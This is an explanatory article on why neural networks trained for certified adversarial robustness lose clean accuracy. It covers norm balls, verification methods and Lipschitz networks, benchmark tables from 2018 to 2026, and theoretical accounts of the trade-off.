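# The accuracy cost of certified robustness in neural networks

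## Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the ways of certifying a network

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person can't see the difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change an adversarial perturbation. Two groups discovered this weakness independently in the early 2010s. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle that followed, in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. Certified robustness is an attempt to end this cycle. A certified classifier comes with a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change its prediction, whether or not the attack that produces it has been invented yet.

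Networks trained so that their robustness can be proved usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than networks trained without that aim. The size of the difference depends on what one counts, so the definitions matter.

### Perturbations and norm balls

A proof needs an exact statement of which changes it covers. The usual choice is a ball around the original input, which contains every input within a radius ε. Distance depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

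Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write radii as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value in the image change by up to 8 levels at once, about 3 per cent of the range. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 limits the combined change across the whole image. One value can change by 36 levels if no others change, or all 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image can change by about 0.65 of a level each. Comparing the numerators therefore doesn't show which test is harder. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 443/255, twelve times the ℓ2 radius.

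Eric Wong and colleagues chose the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. They multiplied the ℓ∞ radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels; with all 3,072 colour values it gives about 63/255. The match between the two radii is therefore a rough convention, and a score at one cannot be converted into a score at the other.

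### Four accuracy figures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, at a given radius, is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within that radius. Researchers would like to know robust accuracy, but they usually cannot compute it exactly because each image has too many variants within the radius to check one by one. Instead, they bound it from above and below.

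Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after known attacks. A typical attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that changed the prediction to a two. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, empirical robust accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

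Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has proved robustness within the radius. A proof method can fail on an image that is in fact robust, so this figure can only underestimate. Together:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, exact robust accuracy and certified accuracy are rarely all known for one network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports all four for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy was 95.98 per cent and accuracy under the PGD attack was 90.97 per cent. Exact robust accuracy was 90.26 per cent, which is 0.71 points below the PGD figure and 5.67 points above the 84.59 per cent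 that an earlier proof method had certified.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the proof method. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that networks trained with one kind of bound can have lower certified accuracy when evaluated with another. A certificate proves only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball. That prediction may be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also labels correctly.

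### Ways of certifying a network

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the highest-scoring class. To prove robustness at an image, a program called a verifier must show that the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the ball. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. For networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, this problem is NP-complete, and the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

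The leading tools work by branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound on the lead. If that bound is inconclusive, they pick a neuron whose input might be positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases, and bound each case again. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual contest in 2026, works this way (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When a complete verifier runs out of time on an image, the image stays undecided and evaluators count it as uncertified. A smaller problem is that many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, so results very close to the decision boundary can differ on a real machine.

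An incomplete verifier computes only a lower limit on the lead. If that limit is positive, the image is certified; if not, the result is inconclusive. The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the layers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a toy example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y, which proves that y is never negative. In a layer with weight matrix W and offset b, an interval with centre μ and half-width r becomes one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its limits can be far too wide because it does not account for how neurons vary together.

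IBP is the loosest of a family of methods called convex relaxations, which replace the exact set of values that neurons can take with a larger convex set that is easier to bound. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the exact graph is a bent line. The triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) contains this line, has only straight edges, and is a tighter relaxation than IBP's box.

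Bounds that are fast to compute can also be used in training. The ideal objective is to minimize the worst loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a perturbed input found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training usually minimizes an upper bound, most often from IBP, and the more successful recent methods combine the two. The training method has a large effect on verification time. Tjeng and colleagues ran their complete verifier on two MNIST networks of identical shape, each with 4,804 ReLUs. Verification took an average of 136 seconds per image for the adversarially trained network and 3.5 seconds for the one with certified training, largely because the second had far fewer undecided neurons to split (121 per image instead of 546).

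Lipschitz networks need no separate verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a perturbation has ℓ2 length δ. The vector of scores then moves by at most Lδ. The most damaging move lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by √2·Lδ. The prediction is therefore safe within

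certified ℓ2 radius = (winning score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it. With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.1414, just enough to cover 36/255. The formula is of little use on an ordinary network because the true L is unknown. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper limit, but on an ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues tested, their computed limit was about 40 times their estimate of the real constant. Using the larger value shrinks every certified radius by the same factor. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by constraining each layer so that its output cannot change by more than its input does, then training for wide score margins.

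Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The certificate holds with high probability, and its radius grows with the winning class's share of the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

### A worked example

The example below compares three networks of the same architecture on 1,000 test images. The counts are scaled down from Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Mao and colleagues report only clean accuracy for the standard network.

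| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Still correct after attack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 913 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained | 887 | 724 | about 0 |
| Certified | 788 | 677 | 644 |

The clean accuracies, in the first column, are 91.3, 88.7 and 78.8 per cent. The certified network has a certified accuracy of 64.4 per cent, and its robust accuracy must lie between 64.4 and 67.7 per cent.

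The robustness cost is the clean accuracy lost by making a network robust without requiring a proof. In this example it is 913 − 887 = 26 images, or 2.6 percentage points. The certification cost is the further clean accuracy lost by requiring that the robustness be provable. Here it is 887 − 788 = 99 images, or 9.9 points, which is most of the total loss.

The certified network labels 788 images correctly and has proofs for 644 of them. The other 144 are still labelled correctly, but a proof is missing or impossible, so they are not a loss of clean accuracy. Some papers compare the certified accuracy of one network with the clean accuracy of another. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, contrasts 60.5 per cent certified accuracy with more than 95 per cent standard accuracy. That gap combines lost clean accuracy with missing robustness and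 missing proofs.

The split between the two accuracy losses also depends on how the intermediate, adversarially trained network was trained. Losing the 99 images does not bring extra resistance to attack, since the certified network survives attack on 677 images and the adversarially trained one on 724. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found the same ordering on most of the tasks they compared.

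### Robust without a proof, provable without robustness

The "about 0" in the table is based on only ten images. Mao and colleagues gave their verifier 1,000 seconds for each image, and it certified none of them. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a larger check on a similar network, with 500 images and up to 600 seconds each, and certified 1.2 per cent. Yet that network stayed correct on 73 per cent of test images under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack suite, and much of this resistance may be genuine. The network's robust accuracy lies somewhere between 1.2 and 73 per cent, but current verifiers cannot pin it down in reasonable time.

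Brau and colleagues stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other, and they give a linear classifier as an example of a model that is easy to certify but not necessarily robust. Its decision boundary is flat, so the exact distance from any input to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. This formula immediately gives every image an exact certificate. But if most images lie 0.01 from the boundary, their certified radius is only 0.01, and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is close to zero.

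A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to certify, but with ten equally common classes, it is right only 10% of the time. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that such constant functions become optimal in their training method when the required radius is extremely large. Some conflict between robustness and accuracy is therefore certain at extreme radii. Researchers dispute why accuracy already falls so much at radii where a person would hardly notice the perturbation, and how much of that loss better methods could recover.

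### Four explanations

One explanation for the accuracy cost is that the data make it unavoidable. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that every robust classifier has to give up some clean accuracy when classes overlap, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues the same for data where high accuracy depends on many weak cues that a small perturbation can overturn. A second explanation is that training sets are too small, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist but take more examples to learn than an ordinary one. A third is that the mathematical bounds used in training are loose, so the network gives up accuracy to guard against a worst case that no real perturbation reaches. The last is that the cost comes from avoidable choices of loss function, tuning and model size. In support of this, Kaulen, Shavit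 and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, systematically searched the settings of existing methods and often found versions that beat the published results on clean and certified accuracy at once.

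## Measured accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018 to 2026

Unlike randomized smoothing, deterministic methods give certificates that hold with certainty. Researchers compare these methods mainly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two harder sets of photographs, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and ImageNet has more than a million larger images in 1,000 classes.

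The measured accuracy loss depends on the standard network used for comparison. Most ℓ∞ results use a small seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7. A standard CNN7 reaches 91.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the ℓ∞ table below uses that figure. The ℓ2 networks are larger and more varied, so a stronger baseline is fairer for them. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) took a large network pre-trained on 940 million images and fitted only its last layer to each dataset. It reached 94 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 82 per cent on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet figure is a harsh comparison because no certified network in the tables was trained on nearly as many images. For MNIST, the table lists ">99" because small standard networks exceed 99 per cent. For ImageNet, it uses ResNet-50, an older standard network with about 76 per cent accuracy, although newer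 ones do considerably better.

### Scores under the ℓ∞ norm

In 2018, Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, certified about 94 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1. Gowal and colleagues raised that to almost 98 per cent the same year with IBP training. They also certified 92 per cent of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3 and 32 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

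CROWN-IBP (2020) kept IBP for the inner layers and used a tighter linear relaxation for the network's output. SABR (2023) and MTL-IBP (2024) brought attacks into the training loss. SABR searches for an adversarial example and then runs IBP over a small box around it, which makes the bounds much narrower than they would be over the whole ball. MTL-IBP adds up two losses:

training loss = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

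Two methods from 2026 train the certified network to match the outputs or internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. CC-Dist, by De Palma, matches the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the certified network's class probabilities on an attacked image to match the teacher's on the clean image.

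All of these are ReLU networks. SortNet and the ℓ∞-distance network are built differently, with neurons that are themselves 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm.

Kaulen and colleagues collected most of the older scores from the original publications, and the rows marked "retuned" come from their 2026 search over the settings of existing methods. The AD-CERT, CC-Dist and SortNet rows, and all the MNIST rows at 0.1, come from Melis and colleagues. The two networks trained with extra, computer-generated images come from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023). All figures are percentages. Scores marked "history" are from before 2025.

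| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Year | Clean | Certified | Standard network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | SortNet | 2022, history | 99.01 | 98.14 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 2024, history | 98.87 | 98.26 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 99.18 | 98.37 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 99.25 | 98.53 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 2021, history | 97.67 | 93.10 | >99 |
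| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 2023, history | 98.75 | 92.98 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 98.80 | 93.62 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 2026 | 98.52 | 94.00 | >99 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 98.85 | 93.98 | >99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 2020, history | 71.52 | 53.97 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 2021, history | 66.84 | 52.85 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 2023, history | 79.24 | 62.84 | 91.3 |
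| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 80.11 | 63.24 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 2026 | 81.96 | 64.11 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 79.87 | 64.54 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.55 | 64.60 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 2020, history | 46.29 | 33.38 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 2021, history | 48.94 | 34.97 | 91.3 |
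| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 2022, history | 54.84 | 40.39 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 2023, history | 52.38 | 35.13 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance network, generated images | 2023, history | 62.02 | 37.53 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet, generated images | 2023, history | 54.75 | 41.78 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 53.35 | 35.44 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 51.87 | 35.74 | 91.3 |
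| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 2026 | 55.13 | 35.52 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 91.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 2021, history | 25.92 | 17.87 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 2023, history | 28.85 | 20.46 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 37.56 | 26.09 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR, retuned | 2026 | 42.10 | 27.42 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 39.75 | 30.67 | 82 |
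| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 2026 | 43.78 | 27.88 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 82 |

On MNIST the loss is small. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 99.25% at a radius of 0.1 and 98.85% at 0.3, so the loss is at most 0.75 and 1.15 points. A radius of 0.3 is large, equal to about 76 of the 255 brightness levels and almost ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius. The loss is probably small even at this radius because the digits are nearly black and white. A change of 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white, and rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two would undo most perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues found that several methods, including plain IBP, score almost the same at 0.3, and they suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit there.

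Progress has been clearest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The CROWN-IBP and IBP networks of 2020 and 2021 were 20 to 24 points less accurate on clean images than a standard CNN7. The 2026 networks are 9 to 12 points less accurate than the CNN7, and their certified accuracy is more than 10 points higher than that of the earlier networks.

At 8/255 much less has changed. AD-CERT certifies 35.84 per cent of test images, less than four points more than Gowal and colleagues did in 2018, and its clean accuracy is still almost 38 points below the standard network's. The retuned MTL-IBP network in the table had to train with far more weight on the loose IBP bound at 8/255 than at 2/255. The search selected an α of 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.488 at 8/255, close to the highest value allowed.

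Networks that are not built from ReLUs have the best scores at 8/255. SortNet with generated images reached 41.78 per cent certified accuracy in 2023, and no 2026 result in the table matches that. The ℓ∞-distance network beat AD-CERT on both clean and certified accuracy, although it was trained with a million generated images and AD-CERT with none. It still lost 29 points of clean accuracy. SortNet's advantage disappears at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, without generated images, it reached 67.72 per cent clean and 56.94 per cent certified accuracy, well behind SABR.

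Certification probably accounts for only a small part of the accuracy gap on TinyImageNet, which looks the largest at about 40 points below the 82 per cent baseline. The adversarially trained CNN7 that served as AD-CERT's teacher reached only 46.78 per cent, 6.72 points more than its certified student, because a small network without pre-training does poorly on 200 classes.

Small differences between the 2026 rows mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from different random starting points, scores had a standard deviation of up to half a point, about the gap in certified accuracy between AD-CERT and CC-Dist at 2/255. Results can differ more between research groups. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and certified 59.80 per cent at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's result. The retuned MTL-IBP network certifies about 2.5 points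 more than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, although Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best ReLU method in all five settings.

All the scores are probably also too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by test accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search at 2/255 with separate validation images, every method did worse.

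### Scores under the ℓ2 norm

For ℓ2 perturbations, the leading deterministic methods are 1-Lipschitz networks. Each certificate needs only one run of the network, as Brau and colleagues stress, so researchers can certify the full ImageNet test set. Kaulen and colleagues' complete verifier took about 1,300 hours for their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This helps explain why the ℓ∞ table stops at TinyImageNet.

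Most of these networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. The Cayley method (2021) lets training change a matrix V that satisfies Vᵀ = −V, and then computes the weights as

W = (I + V)⁻¹(I − V)

which is always orthogonal. SOC, from the same year, uses the matrix exponential of V instead. Such conversions add work to every training step, and most networks of this kind stayed small.

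Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dropped the conversion. Their training procedure multiplies each orthogonal matrix by one very close to the identity, which keeps the result almost orthogonal. Once per pass through the data, it replaces the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. They also replaced convolutions with shifts of the feature maps. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so that it only shifts its input and possibly flips the sign.

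The next table gives scores at 36/255, except in the last two rows. "Generated" again means that training used extra images from a generative model. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report all the scores except those for GloRo and CHORD LiResNet, which come from Hu, Leino and colleagues.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | Method | Year | Clean | Certified | Standard network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Cayley | 2021, history | 74.6 | 61.4 | 94 |
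| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | SOC | 2021, history | 76.3 | 62.6 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LOT | 2022, history | 77.1 | 64.3 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | SLL | 2023, history | 73.3 | 64.8 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LiResNet | 2023, history | 81.0 | 69.8 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet, generated | 2023, history | 87.0 | 78.1 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, generated | 2025 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 94 |
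| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated, larger model | 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 94 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 2021, history | 35.5 | 22.4 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet, generated | 2023, history | 48.4 | 37.0 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 2025 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 82 |
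| ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet | 2023, history | 45.6 | 35.0 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet, generated | 2023, history | 49.0 | 38.3 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 2025 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, generated | 2025 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 2023, history | 18.8 | 14.2 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 76 |

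On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap to the standard network fell over five years from about 19 points with Cayley to 9 with LipNeXt. With generated images and a 512-million-parameter model, the gap is 1.3 points. Certified accuracy rose by 20 points over the same period.

That last gap of 1.3 points somewhat understates how much accuracy LipNeXt loses. The 94 per cent baseline comes from a network with only its last layer trained on CIFAR-10, and standard networks trained fully on the task have passed 99 per cent. The generated images also depend slightly on outside data. The model that generated them was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set, but Hu, Leino and colleagues then used their network pre-trained on 940 million images to discard the fifth of the images that matched their labels worst. This filtering added only 0.4 points of certified accuracy in their CIFAR-10 test.

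Part of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A version with 64 million parameters, trained without generated images, scored 81.5 per cent clean and 71.2 per cent certified accuracy, close to the scores of BRONet, which has 68 million parameters. Published scores for the same method differ a little between papers. SLL's certified accuracy is 64.8 per cent in the table, but Hu, Leino and colleagues list it as 65.8 per cent.

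The improvement carries over only partly to harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes instead of 10. LipNeXt, trained with generated images, reaches 63.6 per cent clean accuracy and 55.2 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the pre-trained standard network reaches 86 per cent clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters is still 19 points less accurate than ResNet-50, which has about 26 million. Its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with them. Its lead over the latter in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate network for a radius of 1. Its clean accuracy is 35 points below ResNet-50's, and only a little over half of the images it labels correctly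 have a certificate.

### Why the two tables cannot be compared row by row

On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 scores look much better than the ℓ∞ scores, even at the smaller ℓ∞ radius. But the two tests allow different perturbations. If a perturbation changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 2/255, its ℓ2 length is

(2/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.43

This perturbation is three times as long as the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), so a certificate at that radius does not cover it. But the ℓ2 ball also allows much larger changes to single values, so neither ball contains the other.

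Each kind of network does better in the norm for which it was trained, even when certificates in one norm are converted to the other. An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of 2/255 if its radius is at least 0.43, or about 111/255. At the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, the larger LipNeXt model with generated images has a certified accuracy of 55.8 per cent. Its ℓ2 certificates therefore protect at most 55.8 per cent of images against every ℓ∞ change of 2/255, whereas AD-CERT certifies 65.08 per cent. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008, because an ℓ2 perturbation can put its whole length into one colour value.

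The same ℓ2 radius also allows a smaller average change per colour value in larger images. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by 0.65 of a level on CIFAR-10 and by 0.09 on ImageNet. To allow the same change per value, the ImageNet radius has to be √49 = 7 times larger, or 0.99. By this measure, the ImageNet row at a radius of 1 is the closer match for the CIFAR-10 rows at 36/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy without generated images falls from 85.0 to 41.0 per cent between them, but image size can't explain all of that drop, since ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes.

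## The view that the data set the limit

Some of the accuracy lost in these comparisons may be impossible for any method to recover. Researchers have proved that for some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, with or without a certificate. They disagree about whether this is true of ordinary photographs at the radii used in practice.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed an example with two equally common classes, −1 and +1. The first feature, x₁, equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is so small that any one of them alone predicts y barely better than chance.

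Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time. If p is 0.95, x₁ alone is right 95 per cent of the time. To maximise clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the average.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The same attack changes x₁ only slightly, since x₁ is always 1 or −1 before the attack.

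Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this conflict, even with unlimited training data. Call an input matched if x₁ and the weak features indicate the same class, and mixed if they indicate opposite classes. In unaltered data the weak features always come from the true class, so a share p of inputs is matched. If a classifier's error rate is a on matched inputs and b on mixed ones, then

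clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The attack reverses the weak features, so it turns matched inputs into mixed ones and mixed inputs into matched ones. The true label is now the opposite of what the weak features indicate. The classifier is therefore right under attack exactly where it would be wrong on an unaltered input of the same type:

accuracy under attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a

Because p is at least one half, the second quantity can't be more than p/(1 − p) times the first. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore satisfies

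robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent clean accuracy the limit rises to 95 per cent, and a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. Robustness in this example lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and the loss would be larger with a lower p.

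The theorem applies only when the radius is large enough. If the attacker can change each feature by only η/2, the averaging classifier keeps about 93 per cent accuracy under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained standard classifiers on more and more of the weak pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Weak features can therefore matter in real images, at least for a linear classifier on two digits, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a larger network has robust features to use instead.

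*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the theorem doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The altered input is more likely to come from the other class, so a sensible classifier should change its answer. This is a fair point about what robustness ought to mean. But certified accuracy, as researchers measure it, requires the classifier to give the original label everywhere in the ball, and the theorem applies to that requirement.

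### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail the robustness test on an input in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify it correctly but have a decision boundary within the radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two shares natural error and boundary error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

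The certified CIFAR-10 network in the worked example above had a clean accuracy of 78.8 per cent and a robust accuracy between 64.4 and 67.7 per cent. Its natural error is therefore 21.2 per cent, and its boundary error is between 11.1 and 14.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues gave a one-dimensional example in which lowering either the standard error or the robust error raises the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. They compared a classifier that labels every strip correctly with one that always predicts "positive".

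| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every strip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first classifier never errs on unaltered inputs, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label. The second has the lowest possible robust error but is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues used this split to derive a training method, TRADES, which adds a penalty for boundary error to the ordinary loss. In the strip example, a very small penalty leads to the first classifier and a very large one to the second.

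The formula holds for any classifier on any data, so it doesn't prove that a conflict exists. The conflict in the example arises because the strips are narrow. If they were 100 times as wide as ε, the perfectly accurate classifier would have a robust error of only about 2 per cent. Whether real data force a large loss therefore depends on how close images of different classes are relative to the radius.

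### Blurring the data

The argument from Bayes error tries to turn this closeness into a number. Some inputs do not have a certain label. A photograph that seems to show a cat may show a dog from behind, and the picture may not contain enough information to tell. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier on such data, which always picks the most probable class:

Bayes error = average of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

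*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, applies this idea to robustness. A robust classifier must give every point in the ball around an input the same label as the input. In effect, each input's label spreads to the points around it, and points where balls from different classes overlap get conflicting labels. Mathematically, this spreading replaces the data distribution D with a blurred distribution D′, in which each input is shifted by a random perturbation within the radius.

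According to Theorem 1, training for certified robustness fits a classifier to D′ instead of D. This is only loosely true, because accuracy on D′ depends on how the classifier does at a typical point in the ball, while robust accuracy depends on the worst point. Robust accuracy still can't exceed the best possible accuracy on the blurred data D′, because a classifier that is right everywhere in a ball is also right at a random point in it.

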